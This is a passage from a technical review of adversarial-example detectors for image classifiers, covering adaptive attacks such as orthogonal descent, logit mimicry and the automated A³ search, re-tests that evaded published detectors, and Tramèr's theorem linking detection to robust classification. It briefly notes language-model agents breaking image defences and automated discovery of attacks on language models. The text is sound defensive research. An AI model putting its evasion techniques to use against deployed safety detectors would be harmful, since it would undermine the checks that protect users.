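An image with only two colour values might have ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−4, 2). Their dot product is 3 × (−4) + 1 × 2 = −10, which is negative, so the two goals conflict. The squared length of ∇g is 16 + 4 = 20, and the component of ∇L along ∇g is −10/20 × (−4, 2) = (2, −1). Subtracting it from ∇L leaves (1, 2). The next table uses the linear approximation to compare steps of size 0.1 against different directions.

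| Direction | Vector | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇L alone | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| ∇g alone | (−4, 2) | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Sum with λ = 1 | (−1, 3) | 0 | −1.0 |
| Orthogonal step on L | (1, 2) | −0.5 | 0 |

The sum with λ = 1 makes no progress on the classifier, so the step is wasted if the image still has its old label. If the image already has the target label, the step is ideal because it lowers the detector's score without disturbing the label, and orthogonal descent would choose the same direction, (−1, 3). The orthogonal step on L, (1, 2), is also a weighted sum, with λ = 0.5. Orthogonal descent therefore amounts to recalculating λ at every step, according to which condition the image fails and how strongly the two gradients conflict.

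Equation 6 in the paper can mislead anyone implementing the method. It writes the step as ∇L − proj_∇L ∇g, which in the usual notation subtracts the component of ∇g along ∇L. In the example, that component is (−3, −1), so the result is (6, 2), which is twice ∇L, and a step against it raises g. The sentence after the equation says that the result should be orthogonal to ∇g, which requires ∇L − proj_∇g ∇L, the formula used here. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats the ambiguous notation. *PAD* (2023), a paper on detecting malicious software, correctly describes the step in words as a move at right angles to the detector's gradient.

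Orthogonal descent is sometimes worse than selective descent. If the gradients of L and g point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing. If they point in similar directions, a plain step on L would also lower g, and the subtraction removes that progress. In Bryniarski and colleagues' tests with a small budget, orthogonal descent did slightly better than selective descent against two detectors and much worse against Dense Layer Analysis. They advise against applying either attack blindly, since a different detector may make it inefficient in some other way.

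### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and drew the stronger conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. AutoAttack had been run on four of them, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while the researchers' own attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors. They also argue informally that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

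A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated much of this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that experts tend to build adaptive attacks from the same parts, so they wrote a program, A³, that searches through combinations of them. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or applying BPDA with one of three stand-ins. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings at a time on a sample of 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, tests them on twice as many images and repeats until one is left. The next search uses only the images on which that attack failed. The final result is normally three attacks run in sequence.

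On ten of 24 defence set-ups, A³ fooled the model on 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it was about as strong and typically twice as fast. Most of the gains were on unusual defences. On five leading adversarially trained classifiers, the two attacks' success rates differed by at most 0.1 points.

Against detectors, A³ sometimes did better than attacks designed by people and sometimes worse. Stutz and colleagues' detector rejects images classified with low confidence. Their best attack on it left 31.6% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack left 77.6%. A³ left 39.5% with a sequence of three attacks and 26.9% with eight, so it beat their attack when given enough time. Against Hu and colleagues' detector, A³ left 3.1%, while the binary search by Tramèr and colleagues left 0%. For this detector, A³ had selected a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked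 because it didn't make the classifier overconfident.

These results contradict the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least for attacks that recombine known parts. The informal argument still holds, because someone could design a defence whose weakness lies outside the program's search space. But human experts miss weaknesses too. Nearly all of the thirteen defences came with an adaptive attack by their designers, and all of those attacks were too weak.

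Yao and colleagues agreed that inventing a new kind of attack still required a person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly says that, against image defences, a person usually writes the attack code, which then breaks the defence far more effectively than a person could by hand. Software now does some of the writing too. In early 2025, language-model agents could already defeat some published image defences, and the best agent defeated 21% of the real-world implementations in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). *Claudini* (2026) reports that an automated research loop discovered new white-box attack algorithms that outperform earlier ones. Those algorithms attack language models, not image classifiers, but Yao and colleagues had considered this kind of invention out of reach for automation.

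## What happened when published detectors were attacked by someone who knew them?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers re-tested most of the detectors described so far. None kept its published detection rate, and several failed even against attacks not designed to evade them. The early re-tests mostly used minimum-distance attacks, which look for the smallest change to an image that succeeds, so their main result is how much larger that change had to be than on an undefended classifier. Later re-tests mostly limited the size of the change and counted how many attacks succeeded.

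### The first ten detectors

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. They had to rebuild seven of them because the designers had not released their code and did not supply it on request. For CIFAR-10, they used the ResNet classifier from Metzen and colleagues' paper, which had 91.5% accuracy. They tried an ordinary targeted C&W attack on each detector, and where that was not enough to show whether the detector worked, they also attacked the detector itself.

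The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for seven detectors. It leaves out dropout uncertainty, the only detector that made evasion much harder, and two others for which the paper gives no separate CIFAR-10 figures.

| Detector | Ordinary C&W attack | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse and colleagues) | 70% caught at a 40% false positive rate | Succeeds; distance up by less than 5% |
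| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 70% caught at a 40% false positive rate | Succeeds; distance up by less than 5% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | 81% caught at a 28% false positive rate | Succeeds; distance up by 34% |
| Principal components of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | No detectable difference from clean images | n/a |
| Principal components of inner layers (Li and Li) | First stage: 56% caught at a 40% false positive rate | n/a |
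| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse and colleagues) | Not detected in a set of 10,000 images | n/a |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 80% of adversarial images rated more normal than their originals | n/a |

Metzen and colleagues' detector had looked the most promising of these on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's copy detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, roughly in line with the original paper. On C&W images, the best copy they could train detected 81% and also rejected more than a quarter of the clean images. Attacking the classifier and detector together raised the mean L2 distance from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over the image, that increase of a third is only the difference between changing each colour value by 0.8 of a brightness level and changing it by one level.

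Carlini and Wagner found this detector difficult to train, and its performance varied a lot with the settings. Metzen's team might have trained a better one. The 81% is therefore less certain than the result of the second test, where the attacker had the parameters of whichever detector the defender trained.

Li and Li's whole cascade rejected 98% of clean images on CIFAR-10 because false alarms added up from stage to stage. Their other detector, the 3×3 blur, corrected 80% of ordinary C&W images, but an attacker who included the blur in the network did not need to change the images any more than before.

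The kernel density detector was harder to evade on MNIST. Evading it raised the mean distance from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to start noticing the changes. Carlini and Wagner suspect that the detector works there because it is similar to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does fairly well on simple digits.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. In one test, Carlini and Wagner gave half of the MNIST training images to the attacker and half to the defender, and each side trained its own copy of Grosse and colleagues' classifier. Images computed on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's copy 98% of the time, as often as with no detector, and lay only 4% farther from the originals. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training images did as well as one with full access.

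### The black margins of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did catch ordinary C&W images on MNIST, but only because of the black margins around the digits.

The last principal components consist almost entirely of margin pixels, which are black in a clean digit, so a clean digit's coefficients on them are practically zero. C&W makes small changes all over the image, and the detector was in effect picking up the changes to the margin. Raising one corner pixel from 0 to 0.01 is invisible, but it makes some of the last coefficients far larger than any in the training set.

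Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the pixels at the image's border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the earlier principal components, and the detector missed the resulting images.

Carlini and Wagner also tested the underlying idea that attacks depend on the last principal components. A defence by Bhagoji and colleagues discards those components before classifying, so if the idea were right, its classifiers should be hard to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, which kept from 9 to all 784 components. The version that kept 25 was the hardest to fool, needing nearly three times as much distortion as the one that kept them all. But these were fully connected networks, and almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the best of them. Filtering the images in the same way before a convolutional network did not make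 it harder to fool.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' detector combines several alterations of the image, called squeezers, that are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do, using an early version of the detector with two squeezers. The test began with 100 random CIFAR-10 test images, minus those that the classifier already got wrong.

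With no squeezer, the mean L2 distance to an adversarial image was 0.214. It rose to 0.945, more than four times as much, when the image had to stay misclassified after rounding to 3-bit colour. For the 2×2 median filter it was only 0.205, so the filter did not increase the distortion an attacker needed. This is a problem for feature squeezing, because the median filter had accounted for almost all of its success against ordinary attacks. He et al. found the combined detector not much stronger than colour rounding alone. When they combined three separately designed detectors, evading all three likewise took barely more distortion than evading the strongest.

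The tests of single squeezers made the attack somewhat easy, because the attacker only had to keep the wrong label after squeezing. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities before and after squeezing, so an attacker must also keep those close together. Xu and colleagues' final version also had a third squeezer, non-local means.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* attacked the final version on 100 test images, using Xu and colleagues' own network and thresholds. It used the existing C&W attack but raised the confidence parameter κ above the 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the mean L2 change.

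| Confidence κ | Any wrong label | The class after the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) |
| 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) |
| 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) |
| 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) |

The distortion was larger than the paper's word "minimal" suggests. The 96% result needed nearly three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses, and BIM needed an L∞ change of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels, to succeed every time. At an L2 budget of 0.5, C&W would probably have succeeded between 32% and 78% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. A variant called EAD, which also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, did better at low confidence, succeeding 46% of the time at κ = 10 with a mean L2 change of 0.38. So the detector hampered an attacker who ignored it, but much less than its published detection rates implied.

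### MagNet

Meng and Chen claimed only that MagNet withstands an attacker who knows the classifier and MagNet's design but not the parameters of its autoencoders.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that would get past all of them at once, expecting such images to get past MagNet's 16 as well. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded in getting the image classified as a randomly chosen target class. The mean L2 distance from the original image was 0.45, or roughly two brightness levels per colour value, compared with 0.30 on the undefended classifier. They had not tuned the attack and thought that tuning would reduce the distance.

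The released MagNet code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner built it from the paper's description. A mistake in their version could have weakened the defence, but the MNIST test used the designers' code and gave almost the same result. In that test, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the distance between the original and adversarial images rose from 1.64 to 2.25.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

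Ma and colleagues had tried to evade their own LID detector by adding a penalty for high LID to C&W, but the attack never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* interprets this as a sign of a broken attack, since C&W has no distance limit and should eventually succeed. The attack failed because the penalty's gradient accounts only for the image's current nearest neighbours, which are replaced by other images as the image moves.

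The re-test dropped the penalty. Its attack used no information about the detector and aimed only for high confidence. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% with changes of at most 0.015, or about 4 brightness levels. LID passed 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of the unaltered ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

The summary table in *Obfuscated Gradients* instead gives 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget cannot help the defender, so the two figures must measure different things. Perhaps the 5% includes attacked images that the detector caught.

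Ma and colleagues told the re-testers that they had meant LID only as a way of studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. The result matters for that purpose too, because it raises the possibility that only particular attacks produce high LID.

### Two attacks on The Odds Are Odd

Roth and colleagues' noise test was the strongest detector by reported results. Two groups independently evaded it within about a year, both by making the attacked image's logits resemble those of clean images.

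*Are Odds Really Odd?* tested the detector on a 56-layer ResNet with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using fifty steps of targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. It also tried to repair the detector by replacing the statistical test with a small neural network, which takes the logits of the clean and noisy images as input, and training that network on successively harder attacks. The table shows the share of adversarial images caught at a 5% false positive rate, for one of the noise levels tested.

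| Detector | PGD with the C&W loss | The same, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry | Mimicry plus the detector's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | n/a |
| Network trained on ordinary attacks | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | n/a |
| Network trained on mimicry | n/a | n/a | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | n/a | n/a | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Several of these detection rates are below the false positive rate, so in those cases the detector was more likely to reject a clean photograph than an attacked one. Retraining the detector helped only against the attack it had been trained on. After 25 rounds of retraining, it still missed 97% of the adversarial images computed against its final version.

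The experiments don't fully support the paper's conclusion that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The detector had only two hidden layers of 100 units, and each round added only 1,000 attacked images. The underlying classifier was also not adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to make one image's logits match those of another class on adversarially trained classifiers, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on them.

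Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for a wide ResNet at the same budget. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by matching the logits of one real photograph from another class, which fooled the classifier every time and cut detection to 17%. A version of the test that needs more computation combines ten kinds of noise and evaluates thousands of noisy copies per image. It caught only 10%, because with ten chances of a false alarm each threshold has to be looser. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

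### The other detectors of 2019 and 2020

Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested Hu and colleagues' detector, which combines a noise test with a count of the PGD steps needed to change the label. Hu and colleagues had tried their own adaptive attack, but its loss had four terms and no weights to balance three of them. Their results also looked wrong because, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with the logit lead, while those two losses usually give results within a few points of each other.

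The cause was that Hu and colleagues' PGD left out the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the gradient's size. That size can be below 10⁻⁵ when the network is confident and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied. The detector counts steps of the same PGD, so the count is a poor measure of how far an image is from the boundary. Hu and colleagues replied that they had left out the sign deliberately. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector completely, with 0% accuracy and 0% detection on CIFAR-10, but they think the detector would probably have been more effective with standard PGD, which they did not test.

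Their second target was the detector in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* (2019), which rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual for the predicted class. The classifier adds up four scores for each class, but only one differed much between classes. An attack on that score alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the images, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. A second attack, which matched the inner features of a real photograph from another class, fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

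One defence, by Yin and colleagues (2020), kept a good part of its strength. It uses adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class. The version that checks the label of an ordinary classifier kept only 11% robust accuracy. A second version, which chooses the label from the detectors' scores, kept 37%, down from a claimed 55%, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to resist their attacks entirely. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point, so 37% may be close to the true figure.

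It is still lower than adversarial training achieves without any detectors. The remaining robustness probably came from the adversarial training, which the detectors seem to have made less effective.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences in their study, offering the code or the adversarial images. Twelve replied and accepted the results. These replies are useful because a re-test can also contain bugs, as the dispute over "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" later showed.

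### Trapdoors and the 2021 re-tests

Carlini attacked an early version of the trapdoor detector in 2020, and its designers changed the defence before the final paper. Among other changes, they made the detector leave out a random sample of activations when comparing an image with the trapdoor's signature. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked the published version and three other recent detectors. They describe all four as previously unbroken, which for the trapdoor detector can only refer to the revised design.

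Each attack on an image aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and counted as a success if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image. The table compares the success rates that the original papers reported or implied with those of the better of the two new attacks, at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed, ε = 0.01 | Achieved, ε = 0.01 | Achieved, ε = 0.031 |
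|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% |

A budget of 0.01 let the attacker change each pixel value by only about two and a half brightness levels, a third of the usual limit. On the same classifier, the trapdoor detector had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994 against FGSM, which was drawn to the trapdoor, but it was useless against an attacker who avoided the trapdoor.

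Dense Layer Analysis did best, stopping 17% of attacks at the small budget. With a threshold that rejected half of all clean images, it would stop 56%. At that impractical threshold, trapdoors would stop only 7% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives the attack a success rate above 99.9%.

Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images to the designers of trapdoors and Dense Layer Analysis, who confirmed that the attacks worked. The team had converted the trapdoor models from one software library to another, so this confirmation settled doubts about whether the conversion had affected the result.

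The steganalysis result is the least certain. Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in images, and this detector borrows its statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels. Its designers thought CIFAR-10 images were too small to provide enough of these, so it was tested on ImageNet. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version that used only the simpler of the two sets of statistics, with a small neural network in place of the original ensemble of classifiers. They argue that the richer set has the same basic weakness, but they did not test it.

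### Did the re-testers pick easy targets?

These results would be misleading if researchers had re-tested only the detectors that looked weak, or had published only the attacks that worked. Failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones.

Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors are the least open to this suspicion, because they came from the first seven papers to appear. *Obfuscated Gradients* also chose its targets by a rule, covering the defences at one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. It reports the two whose claimed robustness it could not reduce, both forms of adversarial training. LID was the only detector among the defences it covered.

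Tramèr and colleagues had more freedom in choosing defences. They picked papers from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They report every defence they selected at the start, so they left out no failed attacks. They may still have favoured ideas they thought they could break, though including Yin and colleagues' defence counts against that. Bryniarski and colleagues say that the four detectors they attacked were state of the art and came from leading venues, but they don't say why they chose those four or whether they tried others.

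The record also depends heavily on Carlini, who is an author of every re-test described here except *Bypassing Feature Squeezing* and *Are Odds Really Odd?*. Those two papers provide an outside check, since each evaded a detector that one of Carlini's groups also evaded.

Some of the failures have little bearing on the original claims. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues had claimed that their detectors worked on CIFAR-10, and Ma and colleagues had not proposed a defence. But Metzen's detector, kernel density, feature squeezing, the noise test, trapdoors and Dense Layer Analysis all had good published results on CIFAR-10, and all of them failed there.

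How studies chose which detectors to attack matters most when judging the many detectors that nobody has re-tested. The two studies with the clearest selection rules cover eleven detectors, of which only dropout uncertainty made evasion on CIFAR-10 much harder. For a detector from the same period that has not been re-tested, one in eleven is a better starting estimate than the detection rate in its own paper.

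## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly under attack?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if running time doesn't matter. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag an attacked image, not identify what it shows. But a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, with no extra training data. The classifier would be far too slow to run, but the proof provides a way to judge a detector's published results without attacking it.

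### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a test image x with correct label y if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the label y.
- It either rejects every other image within ε of x or gives it the label y.

A system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images on which it is robust. Rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

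The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have changed, and follows three steps:

1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier outputs it.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label.
3. If the system rejects all of them, the classifier outputs a random label.

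Suppose the system is robust on a photograph of a cat when ε is 8 brightness levels, and an attacker changes each colour value by at most 4. If the system labels the attacked image, the label must be "cat", because the image is within 8 levels of the original. If the system rejects it, the search is sure to find an acceptable image, because the original is within 4 levels of the attacked one and the system accepts the original. The search may find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

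d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within 8 levels of the original, where the system labels every image it accepts "cat". The classifier therefore outputs "cat" whatever the attacker does with those 4 levels.

This argument applies to every test image on which the system is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε. The classifier's clean accuracy is also at least as high as the system's, because it repeats every label the system gives. The proof uses only one property of distance, the triangle inequality, so it holds for L∞, L2 and L0. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker repaints one block of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey that inequality.

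The search makes the classifier impractical. If each of 3,072 colour values can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. Gradient descent would be faster, but it might miss the acceptable images, so the classifier would lose its guarantee.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits "no" as 000 and "yes" as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can tell that something went wrong. The receiver corrects the error by choosing the nearest codeword, which works if 000 became 010 but not if it became 110. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, the clean image is the codeword, the attack is the noise, and the search for an acceptable image nearby is the decoding.

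### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x. To turn it into a detector, the defender runs it on the incoming image x̂ and searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. If the search finds one, the detector rejects x̂.

To get a wrong label past this detector, an attacker would need an image whose whole neighbourhood has that label. But if x̂ is within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the search finds a disagreement and the detector rejects x̂. (Under L∞ and L2 there is always such a halfway point. The paper states the converse for any distance measure, but some have no halfway points, and the proof doesn't work for those.)

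This detector is less accurate on clean images because it also rejects those too close to a decision boundary. The best current classifier correctly labels about 96% of CIFAR-10 images when they are clean and 75% under attacks of up to 8/255. A detector built from it could handle attacks of up to 16/255 on those 75%, but it would reject at least a fifth of all clean images.

In principle, then, allowing a defence to reject images can double the budget it withstands. That would be useful because the best classifier that Tramèr used for comparison kept 79% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 but only 59% at 10/255.

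### Checking published claims

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The other can reject images, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Experts would doubt the classifier immediately, because the best one trained without extra photographs had reached only about 79%. The detector deserves the same doubt, because by the theorem anyone who had it could build the classifier. It might still seem more plausible, since so many papers report high detection rates.

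Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to reach 90%, even with unlimited time, and that the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Later progress weakens this argument a little. Synthetic images from diffusion models trained only on CIFAR-10 have raised robust accuracy by several points without any new photographs, so computation can apparently make up for some missing data. But that computation happens during training, while the classifier in the theorem needs extra computation each time it labels an image. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reports that Croce and others tested several defences of this second kind in 2022. None did better than an ordinary robust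 classifier under adaptive attack, and all took longer to run.

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of up to 20% and a miss rate of up to 19% on CIFAR-10, against attacks with an L2 limit of 4.0. Subtracting these rates from 100% leaves at least 56%, so the theorem implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2.0. The best known classifier had 10% robust accuracy at that limit.

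The table lists the eight detectors with CIFAR-10 results, including others by Miller and colleagues and by Ma and Liu.

| Detector | Budget | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
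| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* | L∞, 26/255 | At least 80% | 44% |

Across all the datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, but none of their papers mentioned this. Tramèr compares this to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's signs that a proof is wrong: the method would also prove something much stronger, which the authors never discuss.

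The evidence is less uniform than the count suggests. Miller and colleagues' detector implies an improvement of 45 percentage points, but Feinman and colleagues' implies only 7, and Hu and colleagues' detector scored 7% against 5% for the best ImageNet classifier. The comparison may also be unfair to classifiers at the larger budgets, since their designers probably trained them for smaller ones. Most of the detection rates come from a few fixed attacks, which the review treats as approximating the worst case. Some designers never claimed that these attacks did so, and for them the result shows that a stronger attack almost certainly exists, not that they overstated their findings.

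On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed an attack budget so large that no detector could have worked. The L2 limit was 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a genuine image of an 8.

The two exceptions were an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues and the noise test by Roth and colleagues. The noise test's implied robust accuracy of 66% presumably comes from its designers' own adaptive attack, under which it caught 71.4% of adversarial images. Its headline detection rate of 99% would have implied a robust accuracy above 90%, well above the best classifier's 79%. Although the theorem can expose implausible claims, a detector that passes the check can still fail, and two groups later evaded the noise test almost completely.

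### What the theorem leaves open

The biggest open question is whether a fast detector could exist without an equally good fast classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks based on cryptography for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. The theorem doesn't rule out a good detector for such a task, because the classifier built from the detector would be inefficient. Tramèr considers a fast version of this conversion implausible, at least if it relies on searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts.

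Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study attackers and defenders with limited resources. They prove that for classification, defending by detection is equivalent to defending by giving correct answers. For generative tasks, where one question can have many valid answers, they construct a case in which a defender can give correct answers but provably can't detect the attack.

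These results don't settle the question for CIFAR-10. Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, not just a slightly altered photograph. The defender only has to flag attacks at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs, without recognising each attack. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a successful defence of this kind or one attack that beats every defender using much less computation than the attacker, roughly the square root of the attacker's computation. The proof doesn't establish which applies to photographs.

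Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computation do carry over to detectors. For some tasks, for example, researchers have proved that classifiers with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. If this holds for every classifier at ε, the theorem implies that it holds for every detector at 2ε. (The paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.) Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a similar trade-off directly for two-class problems. More robustness means worse performance on unaltered inputs, no matter how the designer chooses which inputs to reject. They found the same trade-off in experiments on MNIST.

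### Fragile features

The theorem doesn't explain why an adversarial image should be hard to tell from a clean one. A 2019 hypothesis by Ilyas and colleagues about why adversarial examples exist also suggests an answer to that question. As Gluch and colleagues summarise it, the training data contain features that predict the label very well but are not robust, meaning a small change to the image can remove or reverse them.

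Suppose photographs of frogs tend to have a certain faint texture that people don't notice. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use it, because it helps on ordinary test images too. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a cat and get the label "frog". On this account, the perturbation is a pattern found in natural images, which the classifier has correctly learned to associate with frogs. Many detectors are built on the opposite assumption, that perturbations are foreign to natural images. The same texture would help any other network trained on similar photographs, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

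The altered photograph would still be unusual, because it combines a cat's shape with a frog's texture. To detect the conflict, a detector would have to recognise the cat despite the misleading texture, and a network that can do that could label the image correctly. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't mean that every attack is hard to detect. PGD, for example, often pushes an image much further than necessary to change the classifier's label, and may leave obvious traces.

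### Training a detector against its own attacker

If detection is about as hard as robust classification, the most promising approach may be the one that works for classifiers, which is to train against fresh attacks. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017 with their detector on a network's inner layers. They designed an attack on both networks that repeats the step

(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_classifier) + σ · sign(∇J_detector)

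where each J is the loss of one network and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the detector counts. With σ = 0.3, a colour value moves by a full step if the two signs agree. If they disagree, it moves by 0.4 of a step in the direction that fools the classifier.

With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, this attack reduced the ordinary detector's accuracy almost to chance and the classifier's to below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector on attacks recomputed for every batch, each with a random σ. Whatever σ the attacker chose, the new detector was more than 70% accurate on equal numbers of clean images and successful adversarial ones.

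The attacker in this test could change each colour value by only one brightness level, an eighth of the usual budget. The result is also modest by the theorem's standard. The detector's accuracy of 70% means that its false positive rate and miss rate add up to 60%. Adding the classifier's clean error of 8.7% gives a total of 68.7%, so robust accuracy with detection was at least 31%. From this, the theorem gives a classifier with only 31% robust accuracy against changes of half a level.

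#### Teaching the network to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used no separate detector. They trained a classifier to lose confidence as an attack pushes an image away from the original, so that a threshold on its highest class probability can reject attacked images. For a perturbation δ, the network has to predict a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all ten classes. The weight on the correct label is

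λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, and the network should give the correct class a probability of about 41%. At half the budget, λ is only 0.001, and the network should give all classes almost equal probability. The training attack searches for the image on which the network is most confident in a wrong label, because the threshold would catch wrong labels with low confidence.

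Stutz and colleagues compared the result with other defences using seven kinds of attack, with up to 50 random restarts. They set each defence's threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that it labelled correctly. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with rejection allowed. The L∞ budget of 0.03 is slightly under 8/255.

| Defence | L∞, 0.03 | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
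| Confidence-calibrated training | 31.6% | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, same network design | 40.1% | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| TRADES, larger network | 56.5% | 19.0% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.9% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| LID | 1.0% | 0.8% | 29.4% |

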